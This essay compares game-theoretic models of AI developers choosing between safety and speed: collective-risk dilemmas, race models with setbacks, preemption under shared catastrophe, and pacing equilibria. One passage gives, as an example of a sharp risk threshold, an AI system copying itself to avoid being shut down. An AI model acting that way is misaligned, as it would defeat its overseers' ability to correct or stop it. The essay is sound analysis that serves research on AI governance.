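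Uncertainty about the number need not be spread evenly over the possibilities, though. Suppose the five developers think it equally likely that one careful developer will protect everyone and that one careless developer will ruin everyone. The first developer to take precautions halves the danger. A second, third or fourth adds nothing, and the fifth removes the rest. The outcome is stable with exactly one careful developer or with all five. With one, the careful developer can expect to keep 40 and the others 50, while with five, everyone keeps 90. None of the other four can reduce the danger by taking precautions unless the remaining three do too. People who give weight to both views of AI risk, which is not unreasonable, could get stuck in the worse outcome without any of them being selfish or misinformed.

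The experiment also carries over to AI only partly, because an experimenter can tell all players the same range of possible thresholds and nobody can do that for AI developers. Developers are therefore uncertain about the threshold and also disagree about it, and one that is confident the threshold is far away will behave differently from one that admits it doesn't know.

### Does AI risk have a threshold at all?

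For an actor who cares only about average outcomes, an unknown sharp threshold is equivalent to a danger that fades gradually. The last row of the table above would be the same if each careful developer lowered the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Whether the collective-risk dilemma fits AI therefore depends on how steeply the danger falls as more developers take care, as much as on whether a sharp threshold exists.

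A sharp threshold would make sense if the danger came from one decisive change, such as a system becoming able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. It is at least as natural to assume that the risk grows with each careless developer. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind. Each defector multiplies the group's chance of escaping disaster by the same factor ρ, so the probability of disaster with d defectors is 1 − ρ^d.

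Applying that formula to five developers with holdings of 100 and precautions that cost 10 gives three quite different games.

| Chance that one careless developer causes disaster | Each keeps if all are careless | Each keeps if all are careful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 90 | precautions not worth their cost |
| 5% | 77 | 90 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 33 | 90 | two stable outcomes: all careful or all careless |

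If each careless developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, a developer's precautions never save it more than 5, so it declines to pay 10, although all five would gain if everybody paid. At 20 per cent, precautions save it 20 if the other four are careful, but only about 8 if they are careless, since disaster is then likely anyway. The developers then face a coordination problem in which no developer gains by going first, even though the risk has no threshold. So the main lesson of the collective-risk dilemma, that developers may need to move together, still applies to a gradual danger if each careless developer adds enough risk. If each adds only a small risk, the problem is free-riding instead. For these five, the dividing line is a 10 per cent chance per careless developer, where precautions save exactly the 10 they cost if the other four are careful.

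Most published models with a gradual risk curve put the actors in separate groups. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five neighbouring players. The probability of loss rose with the gap between a group's contributions and its target, and one parameter set how steeply it rose. The curve ranged from almost a step, as in the standard game, to nearly flat, where the risk barely responded to the group's contributions.

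When the target required three of five players to cooperate, steeper curves favored cooperation, and defectors took over under a nearly flat one. When the target required all five and cooperating cost one fifth of a player's holdings, cooperators took over under the middle of three curves, but defectors took over under both the flattest and the steepest.

The risks behind these outcomes, worked out from the paper's formula, make the reason fairly clear:

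| Contributors out of 5 (all 5 needed) | Flat curve | Middle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 5% | 38% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the steep curve, a group that misses the target by one person does as badly as a group with no cooperators. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster always have a defector or two in their groups, so they lose everything and nobody imitates them. Under the middle curve, they still do better than the defectors outside the cluster, so cooperation spreads outwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that ambitious targets call for some leniency towards groups that nearly succeed.

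That advice runs into the same difficulty as choosing a threshold, because a regulator can make its own penalties lenient but nobody has that control over a catastrophe. If one reckless AI developer is enough to make disaster certain, partial compliance is worthless and cooperation cannot build up gradually. If each reckless developer only makes disaster more likely, partial compliance has some value and early cooperators see some benefit. The size of that benefit depends on the harm staying local, though, as it does on the grid.

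### Protection that works only with a quorum

Li and colleagues added a shared safeguard, which fits some proposals for AI better than a plain choice between care and carelessness. Their model has three kinds of actor. Defectors raise the risk, ordinary cooperators contribute without raising it, and protective cooperators also contribute extra to run the safeguard. The safeguard cuts the risk for everyone in the group, including defectors, but only if enough members take part. Their example is a cross-border network for detecting epidemics. A comparable safeguard in AI might be a system for companies to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, which would be of little use with a single member.

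An ordinary cooperator gains by becoming a protective one only if the expected loss it would prevent by completing the quorum exceeds the extra cost. For example, in a group of six, a safeguard might need three participants, cost each of them 5 and remove 80 per cent of the risk. Each careless member adds a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost everyone 100.

- If two others take part and the remaining three are careless, the risk is 49 per cent. A third participant cuts it to about 10 per cent and saves 39.
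- If only one other takes part, joining saves nothing. Making the safeguard perfect would not change that.
- If two others take part and nobody is careless, there is no risk to remove, and joining again saves nothing.

In the paper's middle case, where a safeguard needs at least two participants, making it more effective does not help it spread from a few isolated adopters in a population of defectors. Once it is effective enough, however, a stable mixture of defectors and protective cooperators becomes possible, though universal defection can also remain stable. For some settings universal cooperation is stable as well, so the same population can end up in any of three states, depending on where it starts.

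The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that a group without defectors faces no danger, which makes the safeguard redundant when everybody cooperates. Careful AI developers can still make mistakes, so a warning system would be worth having even among them. This strengthens the reason to maintain a safeguard that already has its quorum, but it gives the first company no more reason to join, since that company pays the full cost and protects nobody until enough others have joined.

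## What do these models add to models of an AI race?

In a collective-risk dilemma, a developer can at best keep what it already has. Real companies build AI because they expect to gain from it, and the first to reach some important goal may gain far more than the second. Race models include this incentive by having developers compete for a prize, and developers can go faster by skimping on safety.

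*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model that is easy to compare with LaCroix and Mohseni's because its population of 100 imitates by the same Fermi rule. Differences between the two models' results therefore come mostly from the game itself and much less from how behaviour spreads. Francisco Santos, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier written the climate model with Pacheco.

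### How the race works

Two developers compete to lead some field through AI. Taking the lead requires W rounds of work at a speed of 1. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost of c and a speed of 1, or unsafely, without that cost and at a higher speed, s. A developer that always works unsafely therefore finishes in W/s rounds.

In each round, the developers share the income from their products, b, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize, B, and two that finish together split it. A developer that has worked unsafely in every round has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned in the race, and one that has done so in half of the rounds has half that probability. A setback affects only the developer that has it, so a rival that has worked safely loses nothing.

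Developers follow one of three strategies. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

A strategy's score is its average earnings per round. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The table leaves out product income and the cost of safety because they are only 4 and 1 per round. It assumes that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

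| Setback risk | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

A safe developer that races an unsafe one gets nothing from the prize, whatever the setback risk.

### Three zones

Two developers earn more by both being safe than by both being unsafe if p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads through the population only if p_r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), which is a stricter condition. For s = 1.5, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give these three zones:

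- Above a setback risk of 0.78, safety is better for both developers and also spreads.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, safety is better for both but unsafe work spreads.
- Below 0.33, unsafe work is better for both and spreads.

They call these the compliance, dilemma and innovation zones.

The second condition depends on which strategy is more likely to take over a population that uses the other one. In a large population, this is the strategy that earns more when half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer then averages 25 per round. An unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p_r), because it earns 150 against safe rivals and 75 against unsafe ones if no setback occurs. The two averages are equal at a risk of about 0.78.

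The dilemma zone contains two different problems, which the paper does not separate. Up to a risk of 67 per cent, cutting corners is the best reply to both safe and unsafe rivals, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe too (50 against 45 in the third row of the table), while the best reply to an unsafe rival is still to cut corners. The race then has two stable outcomes with a coordination barrier between them, much like the collective-risk dilemma. Counting only the prize, safe behaviour spreads at a risk of 70 per cent only if about 82 per cent of the population is already safe. At a risk of 90 per cent, this barrier falls to about 18 per cent.

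Both models can have more than one stable outcome, but the race model has no coexistence point, where safe and unsafe developers persist together. Once the setback risk is above 0.33, each additional safe developer raises the payoff of safety relative to cutting corners, because safe developers share the prize only with one another. The population therefore ends up either all safe or all unsafe. In the collective-risk model, the relative payoff of safety falls once most others have adopted it, and some developers can free-ride indefinitely.

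The copying strategy does not help in a short race. An unsafe rival gains a lead of half a round at the start. The copier then works at the same speed as its rival and never catches up, so it gives up its safety and still loses the prize.

### Better for which "all"?

The innovation zone depends on scoring developers per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, but they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so each round is worth 1.5 times as much. Scoring per round makes sense if a developer can start another race immediately. If the score were the total from a single race, two unsafe developers would stand to win nearly the same amount as two safe ones, but could lose it. Recalculating on that basis with the paper's numbers shows that both do better by being safe at any setback risk above about 1 per cent, so the innovation zone almost disappears. Safety still spreads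 only when the risk is above 67 per cent.

Counting by race seems the better choice for a catastrophe that could destroy the company or kill everyone, because there would be no next race.

The average payoff also covers only the developers. It leaves out the people an accident might hurt and those who might benefit from getting a useful technology sooner. The innovation zone therefore does not mean that society should accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in exchange for a 50 per cent gain in speed.

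### Long races are different

When the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so developers earn almost all their income from products and speed matters much less. With the same costs and incomes, both developers are better off working safely if the setback risk is above 0.5. The strategy of always working safely spreads if the risk is above 0.64. The copying strategy spreads if the risk is above 0.25, because losing one round to an unsafe rival hardly matters over a million rounds.

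Between 0.25 and 0.5, copiers can keep the population safe even though developers would earn more by taking risks. This is why Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races.

Monitoring also works far better in a long race. In each round of the model, there is a chance that someone discovers unsafe work, and the offender then loses that round's income. If the chance is one half, the strategy of always working safely spreads in a long race, whatever the risk of a setback. In a short race, the offender loses a little product income but keeps its lead and can still win the prize, so the penalty barely affects its choice.

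Much therefore depends on how close the prize is, or how close developers believe it is. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, notes in its abstract that believing in a race can make it real through its consequences. Beliefs also matter in the collective-risk model, where perceived risk drives the actors. But that model doesn't include how close actors are to the prize, and none of them gains by acting early.

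### More than two developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already varied the number of competing teams in an earlier race model, so group size is not something that only the collective-risk model can study. Han and colleagues extended their own model to N developers as well. In a short race, the condition for safety to spread becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table applies it to s = 1.5. The paper gives the figure for five developers, and the others follow from the formula.

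| Number of developers | Setback risk above which safety spreads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99% |

The risk above which all developers would be better off if they all chose safety stays at 33 per cent. With many developers, the dilemma zone covers nearly all risk levels above that.

A safe developer wins part of the prize only if every other developer in its group is safe too, because a single unsafe one finishes first and takes all of it. If a developer has four rivals, each 90 per cent likely to work safely, all four do so only 66 per cent of the time, and a safe developer expects about 13 per round from the prize. Cutting corners would earn it about 123 before allowing for the risk of a setback. Working safely is the better choice only if that risk is above 89 per cent.

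The race therefore also has a threshold, the strictest one possible, because one careless developer is enough to take the reward away from the other four. In the five-developer collective-risk game, three careful developers can protect the group even if the other two are careless. Adding developers makes safety harder in both models. In the collective-risk model, a larger group usually makes each member less likely to be pivotal, while in the race it raises the chance that somebody will cut corners and win.

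In a long race, more developers can also weaken the case for safety itself. The market is a fixed size in the model, so each developer's share shrinks as rivals join, while its safety cost stays the same. If product income is 6 per round, safety costs 1 and nobody monitors, two developers are better off both being safe when the setback risk is above 33 per cent. With five developers, the risk must be above 83 per cent, and six would never gain from all being safe. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the market does not grow.

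### When the setback hits everyone

The paper claims that its results also hold when setbacks are collective. It tests this with a parameter, γ, for how much of a disaster spills over. If γ is 0, only the unsafe developer loses its earnings, as before. If γ is 1, its safe rivals lose all of theirs too.

In a short race, the zones do not move at all, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in a shared disaster. In the main example without monitoring, the safe developer earns 0.6 per round from products after paying for safety, while its rival stands to earn 150 from the prize. A shared disaster takes away some or all of that 0.6. The claim of robustness rests on this algebra and on simulations that use the same large prize, which limits what we can learn from the result.

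In a long race, safe developers do have something to lose, so sharing the harm changes the results. Unsafe work becomes somewhat more common as γ rises. The setback risk at which the copying strategy spreads rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the threshold for always working safely rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Safety becomes rarer because an unsafe developer faces the same risk as before while its safe rivals earn less, and actors imitate whoever earns more.

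This version also differs from a collective-risk dilemma in its assumptions about the danger and the prize. The danger does not grow with the number of unsafe developers, so when γ is 1, a single unsafe developer exposes everybody to the full risk, which makes this a weakest-link case. Any other developer can then gain a share of the prize by cutting corners too, without adding to its own danger.

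The other assumption, that developers own nothing except what they earn in the race, matters more. It means a disaster cannot take their earlier savings, their other businesses or their lives. It is also why the short-race conditions depend only on s and N, and not on the size of the prize. Doubling the prize doubles both the temptation to hurry and the loss from a setback. If developers also stood to lose something they held before the race, a larger prize would make haste more attractive relative to that loss. The shared-setback version is therefore weak evidence about how developers would behave if they believed they could lose everything by losing control of AI.

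### One developer's decision in the two models

In the earlier example, five developers each hold 100, and precautions cost 10. In the first case, the danger is private, and a developer that skips precautions has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything it has. Precautions then save it 50 on average, whatever the other four do, so it should be willing to pay up to 50 for them.

If instead the loss is shared and three careful developers are enough to prevent it, precautions save a developer at most about 19, and only about 2.4 if each of the others is 90 per cent likely to take care. Each developer faces the same danger in both cases when precautions fail. But a developer facing a private setback weighs all the risk it creates, because it bears all of it, whereas under a shared loss with a threshold it weighs only the danger that its own choice can remove.

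If the real danger is shared, a race model with private setbacks therefore probably overstates how much the fear of disaster restrains developers. It can still be the more pessimistic model, because developers give up much more by being cautious. In the collective-risk model, a developer gives up the same amount by taking precautions however many others take them, while in the race the amount depends on what its rivals do. Two unsafe developers that slow down together each give up 25 per round before allowing for setbacks, since each one's share of the prize falls from 75 to 50. If only one of them slows down, it gives up all 75.

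LaCroix and Mohseni count lost business as part of the cost of cooperating, c, so one could try to represent a race by raising c. But in the model, a joint slowdown would then cost as much as slowing down alone, and much of the case for an agreement is that slowing down together costs less.

| | Race model with private setbacks | Collective-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer can gain | a prize, and income on the way | nothing beyond what it holds |
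| What it can lose | its earnings from the race | its existing holdings |
| What caution costs | mostly speed, and so perhaps the prize | a fixed share of holdings |
| What caution achieves | removes the developer's own risk | prevents the disaster if the developer is pivotal |
| What others' caution does for a careless developer | leaves it more of the prize | protects it from disaster |
| Stable outcomes | all safe, all unsafe, or either | often a lasting mixture of the two, or universal defection |

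The fifth row concerns free-riding. A careless developer benefits from careful rivals in both models. It benefits in the race because they are slow, and in the collective-risk model because their precautions protect it. That protection gives it a reason to leave precautions to them even if it doesn't care about beating anyone.

Han and colleagues treat the risk as private because the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage and they consider the risk to fall more on individual developers or users. They contrast this with work on climate disasters, which deals mainly with people's reluctance to contribute to a collective target and in which the danger threatens everyone. Private risk is a reasonable assumption for a faulty product or a failed launch, but not for the loss of control over a powerful system, which could harm people who never took part in the race.

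### What speed makes possible

Because speed decides the race, changing a developer's speed is also a way to intervene, which the collective-risk model cannot represent. In their follow-up, Han and colleagues added safe developers that give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If a sanction slows both developers by at least s, neither ever finishes. Punishing then spreads more readily than cutting corners throughout the dilemma zone, even though the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. Weaker sanctions work in only part of the zone.

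The modeling also covers rewards, in which safe developers speed one another up. Developers that give rewards are always worse off than safe developers that don't, so they remain rare, but they displace unsafe developers and are then replaced by those safe developers. In most of the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do.

When the risk of a setback is below 0.33, very effective sanctions do harm by stopping developers from taking risks that would benefit them all. Rewards do not have this drawback. The paper therefore favours rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high. The preference for rewards is less convincing for a possible catastrophe, because it depends on the innovation zone, and so on a measure of welfare that counts only the developers' earnings.

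Neither model includes a developer that could win the prize and also lose everything it had before the race, but race models from 2025 and 2026 do.

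## Does a shared catastrophe restrain developers who also want to win?

A shared catastrophe can restrain developers who also want to win, but only if they believe that holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. A cautious developer may lose the prize, and its caution doesn't prevent the disaster if a careless rival would cause it anyway. Three recent models combine a prize with a shared disaster. In one, the size of the disaster doesn't change how the racers behave. In the other two, self-interested competitors slow down under certain conditions.

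### The 2019 argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five factors that help competing AI companies cooperate on safety. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if a company that is careful alone loses little. It also helps if a company that is careless alone gains little, and if everyone loses a lot when all are careless, which they called "Shared Downside".

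Their reasoning rests on a simple comparison. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. It should be careful itself if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. A larger shared downside means a lower d, which favours care. But a catastrophe that lowers d may lower b by the same amount, because a careful company also suffers from a disaster that its rival causes. A loss that appears in both b and d drops out of the comparison.

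Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100. They split it if they make the same choice, but a careless company beats a careful one, so each gains 50 by being careless, whatever its rival does. Now add a disaster in which each company loses X on average, and let p be the probability that the rival is careful. If the disaster happens only when both companies are careless, a company does better by being careful when (1 − p) × X is above 50. If one careless company is enough to cause it, a company does better by being careful when p × X is above 50. For a company that thinks its rival is only 10 per cent likely to be careful, X must exceed about 56 in the first case and 500 in the second. If the rival is certain to be careless, no value of X is large enough in the second case, because the disaster happens anyway.

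Both conditions have the same form as the one for the collective-risk dilemma, with the forgone prize in place of the contribution. Shared Downside therefore favours cooperation only to the extent that a company can expect its own care to prevent the loss.

Askell and colleagues also noted that a company might race to build a system it considers worse than no system if it thought a rival's system would be even worse.

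### Why the loss can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a model around a similar possibility. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks humans can. Each can deploy or wait, and the game ends when one of them deploys. That state, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

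leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading beats following whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × π), a threshold that does not include D.

The table applies the two formulas to a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the leader, with a deployment cost of 8 and an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

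| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading | Prize at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | −20 | 72 | 35 |
| 1,000 | −128 | −200 | 72 | 260 |
| 10,000 | −1,928 | −2,000 | 72 | 2,510 |

In every row, a state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 10. In the second row, it therefore deploys for any prize between 10 and 260, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, obtain a similar result from a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

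Whether the loss from catastrophe cancels out depends on what happens if a state waits. In the AGI model, a state that waits gets the follower's payoff, because its rival deploys instead. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back its first strike can expect peace. Waiting is then worth 0, and the loss from war still counts against attacking. With the numbers in the second row, a state would attack only for a prize above 260.

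In other words, a state in this model is never pivotal. Suppose instead that the rival would hold back with probability q, and that a state which deploys is sure to be first. If the leader takes the whole prize, waiting is better when

q × (1 − π) × D > π × V − I

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents, and the right side is the advantage of leading. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, a state should wait when it thinks its rival is more than 36 per cent likely to wait too. If the loss would be 10,000, the threshold falls to 3.6 per cent. The size of the disaster matters a great deal whenever q is above zero.

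Tan deliberately sets q to zero. He notes that a RAND Corporation study found mutual restraint to be stable when the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage, but argues that the study covers the period before a race begins. His own model covers a race already under way and assumes by default that the rival accelerates. That may be a fair description of some rivals, but it does not follow from the loss being shared.

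It also means his conclusion that racing is the only rational choice is too strong. If the rival will never deploy, deploying for a prize of 100 gives −128 and waiting gives 0, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, though a fragile one if the prize is growing. Once the prize passed 260, either state would gain by deploying first, leaving the other with an expected loss of 200. Each would therefore want to deploy slightly before the other, which would move deployment earlier and earlier, to when the prize was near 10.

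The threat of catastrophe can also speed up the race. Suppose each state believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Each then believes that being first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, this adds 100 to the advantage of leading, and if the loss is 10,000, it adds 1,000. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium". A state with this belief thinks it is pivotal, but only in preventing a disaster caused by its rival's system. Both states can hold this belief, although at most one can be right.

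### When a state prefers to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful answer with a model that differs in what a cautious state can still achieve. Two states compete to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. There is a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of its system and both states suffer a catastrophe, but only if the winner raced.

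A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which can exceed 1. Two equally capable states have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent when luck plays a small part in the outcome (the paper's uncertainty parameter σ = 0.1).

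The table gives a state's expected payoff for two equal rivals when W is 1. These figures, like the others for this model, are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of catastrophe | Rival pauses: race | Rival pauses: pause | Rival races: race | Rival races: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

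At a cost of 1, each state races regardless of what its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this region Preemption. At a cost of 5, each state's best choice is to do what its rival does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. They call this region Trust. At a cost of 10, each state pauses even if its rival races. They call this region Safe Harmony.

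Two thresholds separate the regions, at catastrophe costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. They are far apart because a pause prevents much more risk when the rival pauses too. Against a pausing rival, racing creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pausing removes all of it. Against a racing rival, pausing reduces the chance only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win. The 2.7-point reduction comes from the cases in which the pausing state still wins. Only a very costly catastrophe makes that small reduction worth a much lower chance of winning.

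This relates directly to Tan's result. If luck mattered even less, a cautious state would almost never beat a racing one, and its pause would prevent almost nothing. The next table shows how the two thresholds change.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
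| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, since a state that loses safely still gets something. Greater uncertainty (σ) lowers them too. The parameter σ more accurately represents the role of luck in deciding the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it.

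A gap in capability creates a fourth region. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The stronger state then pauses regardless of what its rival does if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state pauses only if the loss exceeds about 3.6. Between those figures, the stronger state pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls Subversion.

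A state that "pauses" in this model still has a chance of winning, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely. So the choice is between careful and hasty development, and the results are less informative about an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence and both states give up the prize.

It is also hard to say which region describes the real world. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, and governments' creation of AI safety institutes from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that C has passed a threshold, because C measures the catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and states may also have come to expect more from winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the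 Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Keeping pace with safety

In both models so far, each state makes one decision and cannot react to its rival. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and continuously adjust their speeds between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of full speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it can become more likely as the gap grows.

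A firm's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's grows. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. In the paper's worked example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half. The unit of time is arbitrary, but the numbers are easier to read if it is ten years. Full-speed development then adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's profits and takes 10 per cent a year from its rival's, and the firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year.

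The equilibrium that keeps the firms near the safety level uses what the paper calls the pacing profile:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead makes its best reply to a racing follower. It may advance exactly as fast as safety does, pause until safety or its rival catches up, or race on.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the safety level and advance at the speed of safety once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

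Whether this holds depends on how dangerous racing is. Because the danger changes as the firms pull away from safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level equally costly. They then derive two cutoffs:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

In the example, the two cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. The first comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the speed of safety. Below a hazard of 5 per cent, the 5 extra points of growth outweigh the risk, so both firms prefer to race and permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. The second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. If it slows down alone, it gives up 10 points of growth. Above a hazard of 10 per cent, a leader would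 still do better to spend at least a short time at the safety level, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In the paper's example, where the hazard is 9 per cent, each firm's future profits are worth 4 times its current yearly profit if both pace and about 3.45 times if both race. Yet a firm cannot reach the better outcome by slowing down alone. A leader that starts at the safety level with a small lead, waits there for a rival that always races, and then races too earns about 3.40 times its current yearly profit, compared with 3.45 if it races at once.

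The two equilibria coexist because firms take profits from each other, which creates a gap of (1 − g) × β between the cutoffs. If β were zero, the cutoffs would coincide and there would be no coordination problem. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, they would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. In this model, safety research therefore reduces what firms give up by holding back, as well as making systems safer.

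Under the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other still race if they have moved too far above the safety level. Their existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause, and a long wait would sacrifice too much growth. If the hazard is a constant 9 per cent a year anywhere above the safety level, the paper's formulas imply that level firms would wait for safety to catch up only when they are no more than about seven months of full-speed development ahead of it. Firms that wait too long to start cooperating may therefore have no reason to do so.

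The firms in this model stand to lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the harm to society.

### What a visible pause can achieve

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion model, shows more clearly why it matters that firms can see each other. Two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only further development by the leading firm creates danger, so if one firm stops while level with its rival, the danger remains for as long as the rival continues. As in Tan's model, stopping alone does not directly reduce the danger.

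But the technology of the firm that stopped will advance no further, so the other firm only has to weigh the extra profit from continuing against the extra danger. When the hazard is at least as high as the proportional growth in its profits, it stops too. The first firm is therefore pivotal, because stopping changes what the other firm wants to do. It can predict this, so stopping is worthwhile for it after all. If both firms see each other's moves immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they never carry the technology past the point where the hazard matches the proportional growth in profits in any equilibrium.

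The argument weakens when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long and random, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection is not always better, because firms that can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped are tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a type that never stops. If the firms' trust in each other is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

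The September paper adds a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which a firm can secretly race and build a lead it will keep. In the example with a constant hazard of 6 per cent a year, the paper's formulas imply that pacing survives only if the lag is at most about ten months. At 9 per cent, it survives a lag of up to about six years, and above 10 per cent it survives any lag. The model assumes that systems create risk only once firms deploy them. If internal systems are dangerous too, secrecy would also hide part of the danger.

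### What separates the answers

| | Tan | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger the loss | whoever deploys first | the winner, if it raced | the leading firm, while above the safety level |
| Can a rival react to restraint? | no, it deploys anyway | no, both choose once | yes, it sees and responds |
| What restraint costs | the prize | some chance of winning | profit growth, and perhaps a lead |
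| What restraint prevents if the rival races | nothing | a small part of the risk | all of it, until the rival catches up |

The last row helps explain why the models' answers differ. In Tan's model, a cautious state removes no danger because its rival takes its place at once, whereas a firm that leads at the safety level keeps the whole frontier safe until its rival catches up. A single careless actor can bring disaster on everyone in all three models, so that alone does not explain the difference.

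The effect of a larger prize also differs between the models. In Tan's model, when a catastrophe brings a loss of 1,000, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 36 to 76 per cent. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, doubling the value of winning while the harm stays the same halves C, which can move two states from Trust back to Preemption. In the pacing model and the race model of Han and colleagues, doubling the profits raises the temptation and the loss equally, so it changes nothing and only the rates of growth matter.

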